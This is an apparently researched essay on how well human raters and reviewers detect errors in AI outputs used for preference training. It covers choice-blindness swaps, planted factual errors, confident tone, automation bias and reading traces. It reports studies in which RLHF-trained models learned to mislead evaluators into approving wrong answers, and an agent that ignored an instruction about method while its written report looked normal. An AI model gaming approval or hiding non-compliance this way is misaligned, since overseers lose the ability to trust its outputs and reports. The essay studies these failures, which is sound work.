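The same researchers ran an online version that is closer to Wu's experiment, because people read text on a screen with no experimenter present. They moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the midpoint, then asked whether the person wanted to change them. People left 55% of the altered answers unchanged, which implies they corrected 45%, five times the rate at which Wu's raters objected. However, some would have wanted to change their answer anyway, and many cared more about politics than about chatbot replies. A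 direct question seems to draw out many objections that people don't volunteer.

Rieznik and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in each answer they were shown. People were less confident in altered answers, even ones they did not correct. They had noticed something, though perhaps not that the answer had changed. Wu could have run a similar test by asking raters how sure they were that the reply shown was the better one.

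Wu cites one study that addresses whether people accept swaps just to be polite. Remington, White and colleagues (2024), in *Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people*, reasoned that autistic adults are less susceptible to social pressure and so should report more swaps if politeness is the explanation. Sixteen autistic and 21 non-autistic adults chose between faces on a computer, and both groups missed swaps at equivalent rates. With so few people, the study could easily have failed to detect a moderate difference. The autistic participants also chose less consistently when shown the same pairs again. If unstable preferences make swaps harder to notice, they could have hidden a greater willingness among autistic participants to report them. A result about faces is also weak evidence about paid workers who don't want to cause trouble online.

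### Whether the labels were wrong

Raters clicked on a reply before the swap, so all 200 labels record what they chose, whether or not they noticed the false page afterwards. Wu argues from the experiment that the signal used in RLHF is "shaped by elicitation context", meaning that preferences depend partly on how raters are asked for them. The swap supports this only if raters who accept the reply they didn't choose never had a firm preference for the one they did.

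The assumption is plausible for some raters, since people in Grassi and colleagues' experiments reported fewer swaps when they were unsure of their choice, but it can fail. If Maya picks the plain lamp description and then barely glances at the page showing the polished one, Wu's coders would record an undetected swap even though her label is correct. If Tom picks the polished one and objects to the swap, he has still chosen a description with no price.

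The swap tests a rater's memory of a choice. Wu's raters could see the conversation when they chose, and some may have checked each reply against what the user wanted. The experiment doesn't measure this because it doesn't establish which reply met the request better.

To test more directly whether a label reflects a stable preference, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend giving raters the same item again in a later session and giving them equivalent items in different words. They expect many comparisons with a clear difference in quality to pass such tests. Wu lists repeated ratings as a subject for future research.

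A repeat test would have to use unswapped pairs, because accepting a swap can change later answers. *Self-delivered misinformation* reports an experiment that altered people's answers to written statements. People later gave a different answer for 70% of the statements where they had accepted an alteration, compared with 19% of unaltered statements. Nearly all the changes after an accepted alteration went in its direction. Part of the gap may exist because people accept alterations more readily when they were unsure to begin with. Even so, the result contrasts with Sagana and colleagues' study of numerical face ratings, where people's later ratings were within one point of their original 84.5% of the time. If raters of AI text behave more like the people who judged statements, asking again about a swapped pair would partly measure the effect of the swap.

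One objection is that raters noticed more than they reported. Wu replies that this makes no difference to a training pipeline that stores only labels, because it doesn't record what a rater silently noticed. That is true, but the pipeline doesn't record the swap either. In Wu's experiment it would have received the rater's original choice whether the rater objected, played along or noticed nothing, so the argument gives no reason to think the labels were bad.

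Asking for reasons could be more useful for finding recording errors, even when raters don't point them out. If a software bug reversed some labels, and the company showed raters their recorded choices and asked them to explain each one, they would flag about one reversed label in eleven at the rate Wu found. As Wu argues, raters who noticed an error but said nothing would leave the wrong label in the data. The company could catch more errors by having someone compare the reasons with both replies, since another 34.5% of the reasons in Wu's experiment fitted the reply that was missing from the page.

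### The setting, and a later study with a clear request

Wu accepts that professional raters may behave differently from 50 people on Prolific, and that the sample is too small to compare groups within it. Showing only one reply on the page is a more serious limitation, because professional rating software often keeps both replies on the screen. A rater who can still see both needs to rely much less on memory and would probably catch more swaps. Wu chose the single reply partly to be able to trace the reasons.

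Requiring raters to write reasons could affect the result in either direction. Wu points out that writing might make raters think harder about the reply, or might push them to produce something regardless of what they think. Standard preference tasks collect only the label, so many raters are never asked for the kind of explanation that Wu's participants made up. The 21% rate applies to people who have to explain themselves, and doesn't show how often raters who only click would have invented a reason if asked.

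Nobody seems to have published a replication of Wu's experiment since March 2026. The closest later study, *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), substituted an output that didn't meet a clear request. Participants were supposed to get a cancellation letter from an AI and send it. When the AI wrote the cancellation letter, 53 of 60 people sent it. In another group of 60, the AI wrote a letter asking for a suspension instead, and 45 sent it.

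These people had a clear requirement to check, and three-quarters of them sent a letter that did not meet it. But 34 of the 45 said afterwards that they intended a suspension. They may have changed their minds before sending the letter, or adjusted their stated intention to match what they had sent. The other 11 still said they wanted to cancel, and are the most likely to have overlooked the substitution. The researchers asked about intentions only after the letter was sent, so even these answers don't establish what people understood when they sent it.

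## Tests with known errors: which failures raters notice

Unlike the swap experiments, tests with planted errors or an answer key let researchers count how often raters catch each kind of fault.

### An answer to a different request

Hosking and colleagues planted the most obvious fault in these experiments, an output written for a different request. Their models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions from a title and specification, and answered how-to questions. The raters, Prolific crowdworkers with perfect approval records, saw two outputs at a time. When one was written for a different request, they scored it below the other more than 97% of the time, so they were clearly not clicking at random.

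The separate group who marked specific errors also saw stray outputs. They correctly marked these as less relevant and less consistent with the request, and found no more repetition, refusals or formatting errors in them. But they also wrongly marked more factual errors and self-contradictions. An accurate description of a kettle is still accurate if the request was for a lamp, and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a bad first impression and then became more inclined to see errors of every kind.

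If so, some raters were justifying a dislike after the fact, much as Omar justified a preference. Or they may have misread the question and marked anything that was wrong for this request. Either way, a ticked error box doesn't prove that the rater found an error.

Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, found that even crowdworkers who had passed a qualification task raised many false alarms. The workers highlighted errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that AI models had written from data. The researchers rechecked 108 of these highlights and judged 49 correct, four partly correct and 31 wrong. Another 17 marked a real problem but had the wrong label, and the researchers could not decide about the other seven.

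### Factual errors

Hosking and colleagues compared the error marks with the overall scores and found that refusing a reasonable request lowered an output's score the most. Factual errors and inconsistency with the request, such as changing a detail that the request supplied, lowered it much less. Four of the ten error types had no measurable effect, but each occurred in fewer than 1% of outputs, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

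Raters may have given factual errors little weight because they missed them, as Tom missed the price, or because they cared more about something else, as Ruth did. Unreliable measurement may also be part of the explanation. Raters agreed less about factual errors than about any other type (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals), and unreliable error marks make the link with overall scores look weaker than it is.

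Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, avoided that last problem by planting the errors. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then edited the answers by hand where it had not produced the intended flaws. Some versions contained factual errors, and others had spelling or grammar mistakes. Half of the versions were about 100 words long and the rest about 50. One of the worst advised people under stress to drink ten cups of coffee a day and try "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

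A total of 377 crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs and could declare a tie. Twenty people with at least a master's degree, whom the researchers call experts, judged a sample of 200 pairs. Wu and Aji converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, and started every version at 1,000. A version rated *d* points above another has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) against it, where a tie counts as half a win.

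| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers' rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Grammatical mistakes, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

Crowdworkers rated the correct long answer only 66 points above the long answer with several major errors, an expected score of 59%. Experts rated it 270 points above, an expected score of 83%. Crowdworkers even rated the long answer with major errors above the short correct one, while experts rated the short correct one higher.

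A second round, in which raters judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, helps to show whether the crowdworkers missed the errors or forgave them. A rater like Ruth, who saw the errors but preferred the answer anyway, could now mark it down for accuracy alone. But the crowdworkers rated the accuracy of short answers with several major errors at 955, barely below the 963 they gave short correct answers. Most of them had probably missed the errors, as Tom did.

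Some crowdworkers may not have read carefully. Their ratings all lie close to 1,000, as they would if workers had clicked at random, and the main safeguards were good approval records and a 20-second wait before submitting. The experts' ratings are limited by small samples, with some versions appearing in as few as 28 comparisons. The questions needed no specialist knowledge, so the experts, who spent about two minutes on each pair, may have done better mainly because they took more care.

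### Confident writing

Tone affects which factual errors people find. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked errors in the outputs. The researchers also marked a sample of 300 outputs for each error type to estimate how many errors there really were.

The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors and inconsistencies than the researchers. The gap was larger for assertive outputs and smaller for cautious ones. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer in the cautious outputs, perhaps because those were shorter and made fewer claims.

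Tone had no significant effect on how raters judged formatting and length requirements, relevance or self-contradiction. A rater can see whether an output is a list or runs over 150 words, however confident it sounds. Checking whether a claim is true often means looking it up, so it is tempting to judge the claim by its tone instead.

The "expert" annotations in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* came from the paper's own authors, who knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. If they searched assertive outputs more thoroughly, they would have exaggerated the effect. Crowdworkers reported fewer errors as assertiveness rose, but without the authors' marks for comparison, this could mean that the assertive outputs were more accurate.

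*Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a later study with a different design, supports the general finding. It concludes from three rounds of evaluation that fluent language and citations can hide factual errors from human evaluators.

### Careful raters who approve wrong answers

Inattention can't explain every missed error. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited people with relevant experience and paid them more for correct judgements.

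In one task, 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They also saw a model's argument for one of the answers. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on test cases they wrote themselves. The researchers had an answer key for both tasks.

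The evaluators judged outputs from models before and after training on a proxy for human approval, without knowing which outputs came from the trained models. The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model on ratings from a similar task and another on general preferences between chatbot replies.

| Task and training signal | Judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after training |
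|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings from a similar task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, simulated approval | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The overall approval rate rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row, evaluators choosing between two answers ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

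Evaluators still tried to check the outputs after the model was trained. On the question-answering task, they used the full three minutes both before and after training. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and training signal, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

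These evaluators were checking, but their checks were not good enough. A label approving a difficult output can therefore be wrong even when the rater honestly tried to test it.

Evaluators had three minutes to read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (the pieces of words that language models process), which is too much for most people to read in that time. The answer key came from people who had no time limit. Time pressure probably explains many of the errors evaluators made before training, but not the increase afterwards, since the limit stayed the same. The models were small and are now out of date, so the exact percentages are mostly of historical interest.

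### Asking about one requirement

Experts agree much more closely when they judge a single stated requirement, as on a checklist. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two experts judged 250 outputs from tasks such as writing marketing emails and product reviews. They answered yes or no to whether each output met one particular requirement, such as keeping a consistent tone or avoiding superlatives without evidence, and their agreement was 0.94.

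Much of this agreement could arise without careful checking, because most of the answers were probably yes. The study also used an AI judge, which rated the models as meeting the eight requirements of this kind about 94% of the time on average. If the sample covered the eight evenly, two people who each said yes to a random 94% of the questions would agree on about 89% of them.

Purpura and colleagues don't name the measure of agreement behind the 0.94. If it is the share of identical answers, the experts agreed only a little more often than those two random answerers. If it corrects for chance, the result is impressive, especially because these requirements call for judgement, a computer program having already handled most of the mechanical ones, such as sentence length. Either way, two experts can agree and both be wrong, and the researchers had not planted any violations to test whether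 the experts would notice them.

### When the text does not contain the answer

Some requests include instructions about how to do the work. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) gives the example of an auditor who tells an AI system to open each of 50 files individually. The system agrees, then processes all of them with a single command. Its written report may look normal, and only the log of its actions shows that it ignored the instruction.

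Shin had ten people without special expertise judge 29 pairs of sessions from the written output alone. The main result excludes one person who turned out to have information about the models' actions. The other nine reached a kappa of 0.130, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With all ten, kappa was 0.074. The model had followed the instruction in 15 of the pairs, and the majority of the nine recognised none of them.

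Suppose the shop owner asks a model to read the lamp's whole manual before describing it. A model that stops after the first page could write the same 120 words as one that reads the whole manual. A rater who sees only those words couldn't tell whether the model had followed the request, however carefully they checked.

Shin bases this argument on the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory. If *b* is what the model did, *y* is the text it wrote and *f*(*y*) is a rater's verdict based on the text, then *I*(*b*; *f*(*y*)) ≤ *I*(*b*; *y*), where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. So a verdict based on the text can't reveal more about the model's behaviour than the text does.

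The theorem doesn't determine how much the text reveals. A report might give a useful clue by quoting a detail from page 40 of the manual. Shin also gave the items to AI judges, which were right 40% to 53% of the time on average and 60% at best. These scores are weak evidence that the text contained clues. They are above the roughly 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers, but a judge who always answered that the model had followed the instruction would have been right on 15 of the 29 items, or 52%.

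Missing information also doesn't fully explain why the raters recognised none of the 15 compliant sessions. Raters guessing at random would usually have got a few right, so these raters probably favoured some other answer whenever they could not tell.

### Long documents, code and images

Many faults are harder to notice than a description of the wrong product but easier to detect than a secretly unread manual. A rater could find them with enough work, but several recent studies suggest that people miss a fair number, even when finding them is the whole task.

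*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) rechecked 100 human-made records about papers from NeurIPS, a large AI conference. It found that 26% were wrong even though the records had passed a human quality check, and that people often overlooked fine details. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), a second review of a well-known set of summaries raised the share marked as containing unsupported claims from 18.4% to 20.5%. Several experts had chosen the original labels by majority vote. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) also describes errors in summaries that the first annotators missed and later reviewers confirmed.

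All three rechecks used AI output to find possible mistakes. People who review a ready-made suggestion may accept it too easily, so some of the newly found errors may not be errors.

Experts with a narrow task can agree closely even on very long texts. For *LongNovel* (2026), two researchers had to find false sentences in summaries of novels and explain what was wrong with them. Their agreement ranged from 0.82 for mistakes about time to 1.00 for several other kinds, including wrong numbers and invented events. The researchers had also revised the material, which may have made the errors easier for them to find. The two people who marked errors in *Real-World Summarization* (2025) agreed much less, scoring at most 0.34 on a measure where 1 means complete overlap.

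Other errors take specialist knowledge to see. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) includes a small trial in which a programmer and two clinical psychologists reviewed a software specification with three planted errors. They were told only to identify any problems. All three raised concerns about a hidden surveillance feature. Only the programmer flagged a security flaw, and only the programmer came close to noticing a contradiction in the design. Three people are too few to establish a rate. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites another study, in which medical trainees detected false AI statements with 55% accuracy, falling to 44.2% in complex cases.

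Code reviewers may not even consult the request. For *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 software practitioners to review four files. Some passages were labelled as AI-written and shown with the prompt the AI had supposedly received. Fourteen of the 32 used the prompt, either as a requirement to test the code against or as background. A reviewer who ignores the prompt can still find code that would crash, but has to guess what the code was meant to do. The researchers planted faults in the files to make the task realistic, but did not count how many each person found.

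*Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that when people scored AI-generated pictures for realism from 1 to 5, a measure of serious disagreement was 62.2%. When they instead painted over the flawed areas, that measure fell to zero and agreement reached 0.82. People apparently see much the same visual flaws once they have to point to them. But the task was about flaws in the picture, so it doesn't show whether raters would notice that an object in the prompt was missing.

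### From most to least noticed

| Failure | Evidence for its place |
|---|---|
| 1. The output answers a different request, or refuses a reasonable one | Raters scored stray outputs lower over 97% of the time, and refusals reduced overall scores the most |
| 2. The output breaks one stated requirement, and someone asks about it | Two experts agreed at 0.94, and tone did not significantly affect judgements of formatting and length |
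| 3. The output has visible flaws in language or appearance | People agreed closely on flawed areas of images, and crowdworkers rated bad grammar slightly below major factual errors |
| 4. The output contains factual errors or changes details from the request | These errors had little weight in overall scores, and crowdworkers missed more of them in assertive text |
| 5. Finding the error takes a long source text, thorough tests or specialist knowledge | Motivated evaluators approved 30% to 47% of wrong outputs before the models' training and 48% to 70% after it |
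| 6. The model ignored an instruction about method, and raters see only the text | The majority of raters recognised none of 15 sessions in which the model had complied |

The first and last places in this ranking are fairly secure. The order in between is more tentative, because some of the figures measure how often raters caught an error and others measure only how far raters agreed or how much a score fell. Second place also depends on asking raters about the requirement. Raters who give only an overall preference may never think about it, and could then miss a violation as easily as a factual error.

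The missing price in the lamp description is hard to classify under the ten error types that Hosking and colleagues used, because none specifically covers requested content that the output left out. Kasner and colleagues note that highlighting errors in a text works poorly for omissions, which leave nothing to highlight. Tom could have read the polished description carefully and found nothing wrong. To notice the missing price, he would have had to remember that the request called for one, or go back and look.

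## Reviewing an answer that is already there

People often review an AI's answer instead of writing their own. A company that needs to label thousands of documents can have an AI model do it first and pay people to correct its mistakes. A teacher can start from a grade that software proposes. The risk in both cases is *acceptance bias*, the tendency to approve an answer because it is already there. When the answer comes from a machine, researchers usually call this automation bias.

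Suppose Maya's form included a note that an AI had judged the polished lamp description better, and she had only to mark whether she agreed. She might start from the AI's verdict and adjust too little, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Disagreeing might also take more work, for instance if she had to explain why. Or she might trust the AI to have checked the requirements already. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar list from research on survey coding, where people check codes that are already on the form. That list also includes a tendency to assume that a suggestion follows some logic even when it is wrong.

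Acceptance bias differs from choice blindness because the reviewer has no earlier choice to remember. They have to test the answer on the screen or work out their own, so if they miss an error, they either didn't check or checked incorrectly.

### Checking an AI's figures

Beck and colleagues showed 2,784 crowdworkers ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table appeared below a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the worker had to say whether the value was correct. The researchers had prepared the values themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

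They varied three things at random. They made the values for the first three tables either all correct or all wrong, to see whether early impressions of the AI carried over. To reject a value, some workers had to type in the right one, while others only had to click "incorrect". Half the workers saw an offer of a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10%. The researchers then measured performance on the other seven tables, where four of the values were wrong.

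| What the worker saw | Correct response | Share who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| A misspelt number, such as one with two digits confused | Reject | 82% |
| A number from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions | Reject | About 77% |
| A number that broke one of the task's rules | Reject | 31% |
| A correct number that took specialist knowledge to confirm | Accept | 21% |

Workers accepted 69% of the values that broke a rule, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. They also rejected the correct value in the last row 79% of the time, so they were not approving everything. If the four wrong values included one of each type, counting the wrong year and the wrong category separately, these rates and the overall accuracy of about 67% imply that workers missed roughly a third of the errors and rejected roughly a third of the correct values. Most of those rejections would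 have come from that one difficult table.

Having to type a correction made workers reject fewer values, so they missed more errors but also made fewer wrong corrections. Accuracy alone didn't reveal this effect. It was 68% with the typing requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for who the workers were and how long they took.

It has at least two possible explanations. Some workers may have noticed an error and let it pass to save effort, as Ruth did with the missing price. Others may have vaguely suspected an error, failed to find a better number, and concluded that the AI was right. The second explanation would also explain the drop in wrong corrections.

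Neither the bonus nor the accuracy of the first three values made a meaningful difference, as Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) also report in the journal version. Workers were not noticeably more careful after three wrong values than after three right ones, which is evidence against an effect of first impressions of the AI's reliability. Because every worker saw a value for every table, the experiment provides little evidence about whether workers anchored on individual values, and it can't show how many of their errors they would have made reading the tables without help.

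Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. About 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. But suspicion was an advantage in this task because four of the seven values were wrong. A worker who rejected all seven would have scored 57%, against 43% for one who accepted them all. If only one value in twenty were wrong, the same suspicion could easily cause more errors than it prevented.

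### Labels with no single right answer

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, included groups who saw no suggestions, so they could measure what the suggestions changed. Their 410 annotators produced over 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, annotators read excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines and decided which of 20 labels applied, such as "Family & Friends" (a motivation to get vaccinated) or "Mistrust or Skepticism" (a form of hesitancy).

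One group of annotators saw a list of GPT-4's suggested labels under each excerpt. A second group saw the same list with a statement that it came from AI. A third group saw the suggested labels already highlighted among the options. Five people annotated each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

Annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they did not see its suggestions, and 81% to 87%, depending on the format, when they did. Highlighting the labels had a particularly strong effect on unanimity, with all five annotators choosing 38% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 8% without suggestions.

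The suggestions did not save time. Annotators took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though some of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators with suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. Schroeder and colleagues had mixed in a few test questions on which almost everyone had agreed beforehand. Annotators with suggestions did no better or worse on these, so there is no sign that they understood the task any better.

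Not every change should be counted as an error. The excerpts often supported several readings, and annotators without suggestions agreed with each other only moderately at best. With 20 labels to keep in mind, an unaided annotator could easily overlook one that fits, and a suggestion might then improve the annotation. Someone who accepts a suggestion after rereading the excerpt has checked it.

Annotations stop being independent of the model once annotators have seen its suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the annotations with a measure called F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the labels that people chose and adds few others. GPT-4's labels were the same both times, but it averaged 0.47 against people who had worked alone and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions. A developer who used the second set of annotations as an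 answer key would wrongly conclude that the model was much better at the task, because people's labels had shifted towards the model's.

The shift also changed what the data appeared to show about New Yorkers. Annotators applied the label for people who based their vaccine decision on data to 4 of the 200 excerpts when they worked alone, and to 19 when they saw GPT-4's list. Either figure might be defensible, since nobody had established the right number, but a researcher who reported the second would partly be reporting GPT-4's interpretation of the label. Because the shift is systematic, adding annotators would not fix it if they all saw the same suggestions.

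### Wrong grades from an algorithm or a colleague

The annotators in New York's data behaved much the same whether or not they knew the suggestions came from AI. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece on whether the source matters when a suggestion is clearly wrong. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in their own subject, with a grade of 5 out of 10 that came from either a colleague or an algorithm.

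A list next to the exercise marked each of its five parts as right or wrong. Some teachers saw four parts marked right, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. The rest saw only one part marked right, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points off.

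When the grade was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair grade if the harsh grade was labelled as a colleague's and 1.6 points if it was labelled as an algorithm's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the algorithm label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22% of the gap under the colleague label. When the grade was too lenient, the gap was 1.9 points with the colleague label and 1.8 with the algorithm label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

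The label therefore mattered less than the 22% figure might suggest. Teachers' grades were off by well over a point on average in all four groups, even though they could have found the fair grade by counting the correct parts. Seeing the 5 may have anchored their grades, regardless of who had given it. This is uncertain because no group graded the work without seeing a 5, and some teachers may have wanted to give partial credit or avoid very high or very low grades.

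Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted the algorithm's harsh grades because harshness made it seem competent. In their analysis, teachers' ratings of the grader's ability accounted for most of the effect. But teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own grade, so a teacher who had left a grade low could have decided afterwards that the algorithm must be competent, much as Omar found a reason for the missing price.

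These teachers generally had a low opinion of AI graders. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) quotes one of the researchers as saying that distrust "didn't make them more vigilant". This is compatible with the finding that sceptical crowdworkers caught more errors, because Beck and colleagues compared sceptical people with enthusiastic ones, while the remark about teachers describes the group as a whole. Among the teachers, the algorithm label had a clear effect on those who felt confident with technology and little or none on those who did not. That fits the crowdworkers' results, but the subgroup estimates are too imprecise to be conclusive.

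### Following a faulty chatbot

The crowdworkers, annotators and teachers all saw a suggestion whether they wanted one or not. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let people decide whether to ask an AI. Their participants solved seven puzzles, each designed to have an appealing wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

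In the first of three experiments, 238 people could consult a chatbot on each puzzle and 121 worked alone. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the correct answer on some puzzles and the appealing wrong one on others, with a short explanation either way. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong.

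The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were ones people tend to reach on their own, so some of those who "followed" it would have made the same mistake anyway. Accuracy is a better measure. People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with access to a chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. If the faulty chatbot affected only the people who consulted it, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 percentage points, which is a large effect but much smaller than the 79.8% suggests.

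Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. As with the annotators, confidence was a poor indicator that someone had checked the answer.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny and stop reasoning for themselves. The results show that people adopted wrong answers, but they don't always show that people had stopped thinking. Someone might read the chatbot's explanation, find it matches their own intuition, and accept it as confirmation. In another of the experiments, some participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the faulty advice, compared with 20.0% for people without the payments and feedback. So at least some people could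 catch the errors when they had a reason to look, though the group still accepted more than half of the faulty advice.

Ordinary users also seem to question an AI's output less when it looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. In about 12% of them, Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, code or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7) or question Claude's reasoning (3.1).

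A polished appearance may have discouraged scrutiny, much as crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the tone was assertive. Anthropic also offers less worrying explanations. Facts may matter less when someone is designing a web page, and users may test code or show a draft to a colleague without mentioning it in the chat. The differences are small, and because they come from different people doing different tasks, they don't show that the same user would have asked more questions about a rougher draft.

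### People who trust AI too little

Reviewers can also give an AI's answer too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists did this with AI predictions when they judged medical images, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent, although the two partly overlapped.

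The radiologists may have leaned towards their own judgement because they had years of training to draw on, unlike crowdworkers reading an emissions table for the first time. But expertise can't be the whole explanation, because the Greek teachers were experts too. The crowdworkers also overruled a correct value 79% of the time on one table, so lack of knowledge can lead people to reject an answer as well as accept it.

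People accept too many suggestions in some tasks and too few in others, so it is hard to describe acceptance bias as a fixed tendency to agree with machines. A reviewer who rejects a suggestion hasn't necessarily checked it more carefully than one who accepts it, and a test that contains only wrong suggestions cannot separate careful reviewers from people who reject everything.

### Reviewing one answer and comparing two

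An ordinary preference task lacks much of what encourages raters to accept a suggested answer. Nobody tells the rater which output to choose, and choosing either one takes a single click. Both outputs usually come from AI models, so trusting AI gives a rater no reason to favour either. If already being on the screen makes both outputs look somewhat more acceptable, the effect cancels out when the rater compares them. The high acceptance rates for suggested labels and chatbot answers therefore don't apply to preference labels.

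A second output can even make checking easier. Tom might notice that the plain lamp description gives a price and then realise that the polished one does not. But if both left out the price, nothing in either would remind him of it, and he would be in much the same position as someone approving a single answer. The same is true of a false claim that appears in both outputs.

Preference tasks become much more like reviews when the rater also sees a recommendation. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose between job candidates. Their choices showed little bias without AI recommendations, but when they saw severely biased recommendations, they followed them around 90% of the time. Similarly, the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiment read a model's argument for one of the two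 answers.

A rating form can also make one judgement more work than another without recommending either. If raters have to write an explanation only when they mark a requirement as broken, they face extra work like that which made crowdworkers reject fewer values. Ruth already had little reason to report the missing price, and having to explain it would discourage her further.

Anchoring could affect even a comparison between two outputs. A rater who has not thought about what the request requires may take the first output as a model of a good answer and judge the second against it. If Tom reads the polished description first, he may expect lively copy and find the plain one disappointing. If he reads the plain one first, he may instead expect a price. A general readiness to accept whatever is on the screen would cancel out in the comparison, but this effect would not, because it depends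 on which output he reads first.

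## What raters read before they choose

Researchers have recently begun to record which output a rater reads first, whether they finish both, and whether they look at the request again before deciding. A preference label doesn't include this information.

### How to record reading

Researchers usually use eye tracking to study what people read. A camera follows the reader's eyes, and software works out where they are looking. The eyes stop on a word for a fraction of a second, jump ahead and stop again. Researchers count these stops and measure how long they last.

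Accurate eye trackers generally need a laboratory, so de Langis and colleagues had raters uncover blurred text with the mouse instead. According to *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (2025), reading times from this method correlate strongly with those from eye tracking. De Langis and colleagues ignored any stop on a word that lasted less than 160 milliseconds or more than four seconds.

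A pause shows what a rater had in view and roughly for how long, but not what they thought of it. In one of de Langis and colleagues' examples, a user asked for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One reply suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other digressed into the uses of mayonnaise. A rater lingered on its remark that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon", then chose that reply as the more helpful one. The pauses alone don't show whether the remark amused the rater or whether they considered it a fault but preferred the reply anyway.

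A rater can also pause on a word without thinking about it. *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading* cites research suggesting that people's minds wander for around 20% to 40% of their reading time. Conversely, readers often take in short or predictable words without stopping on them.

The polished lamp description also has no price to pause on, so Maya's and Tom's records of reading it could be identical. Any difference in their records would probably be in how they read the request.

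### Three hundred raters and a blurred page

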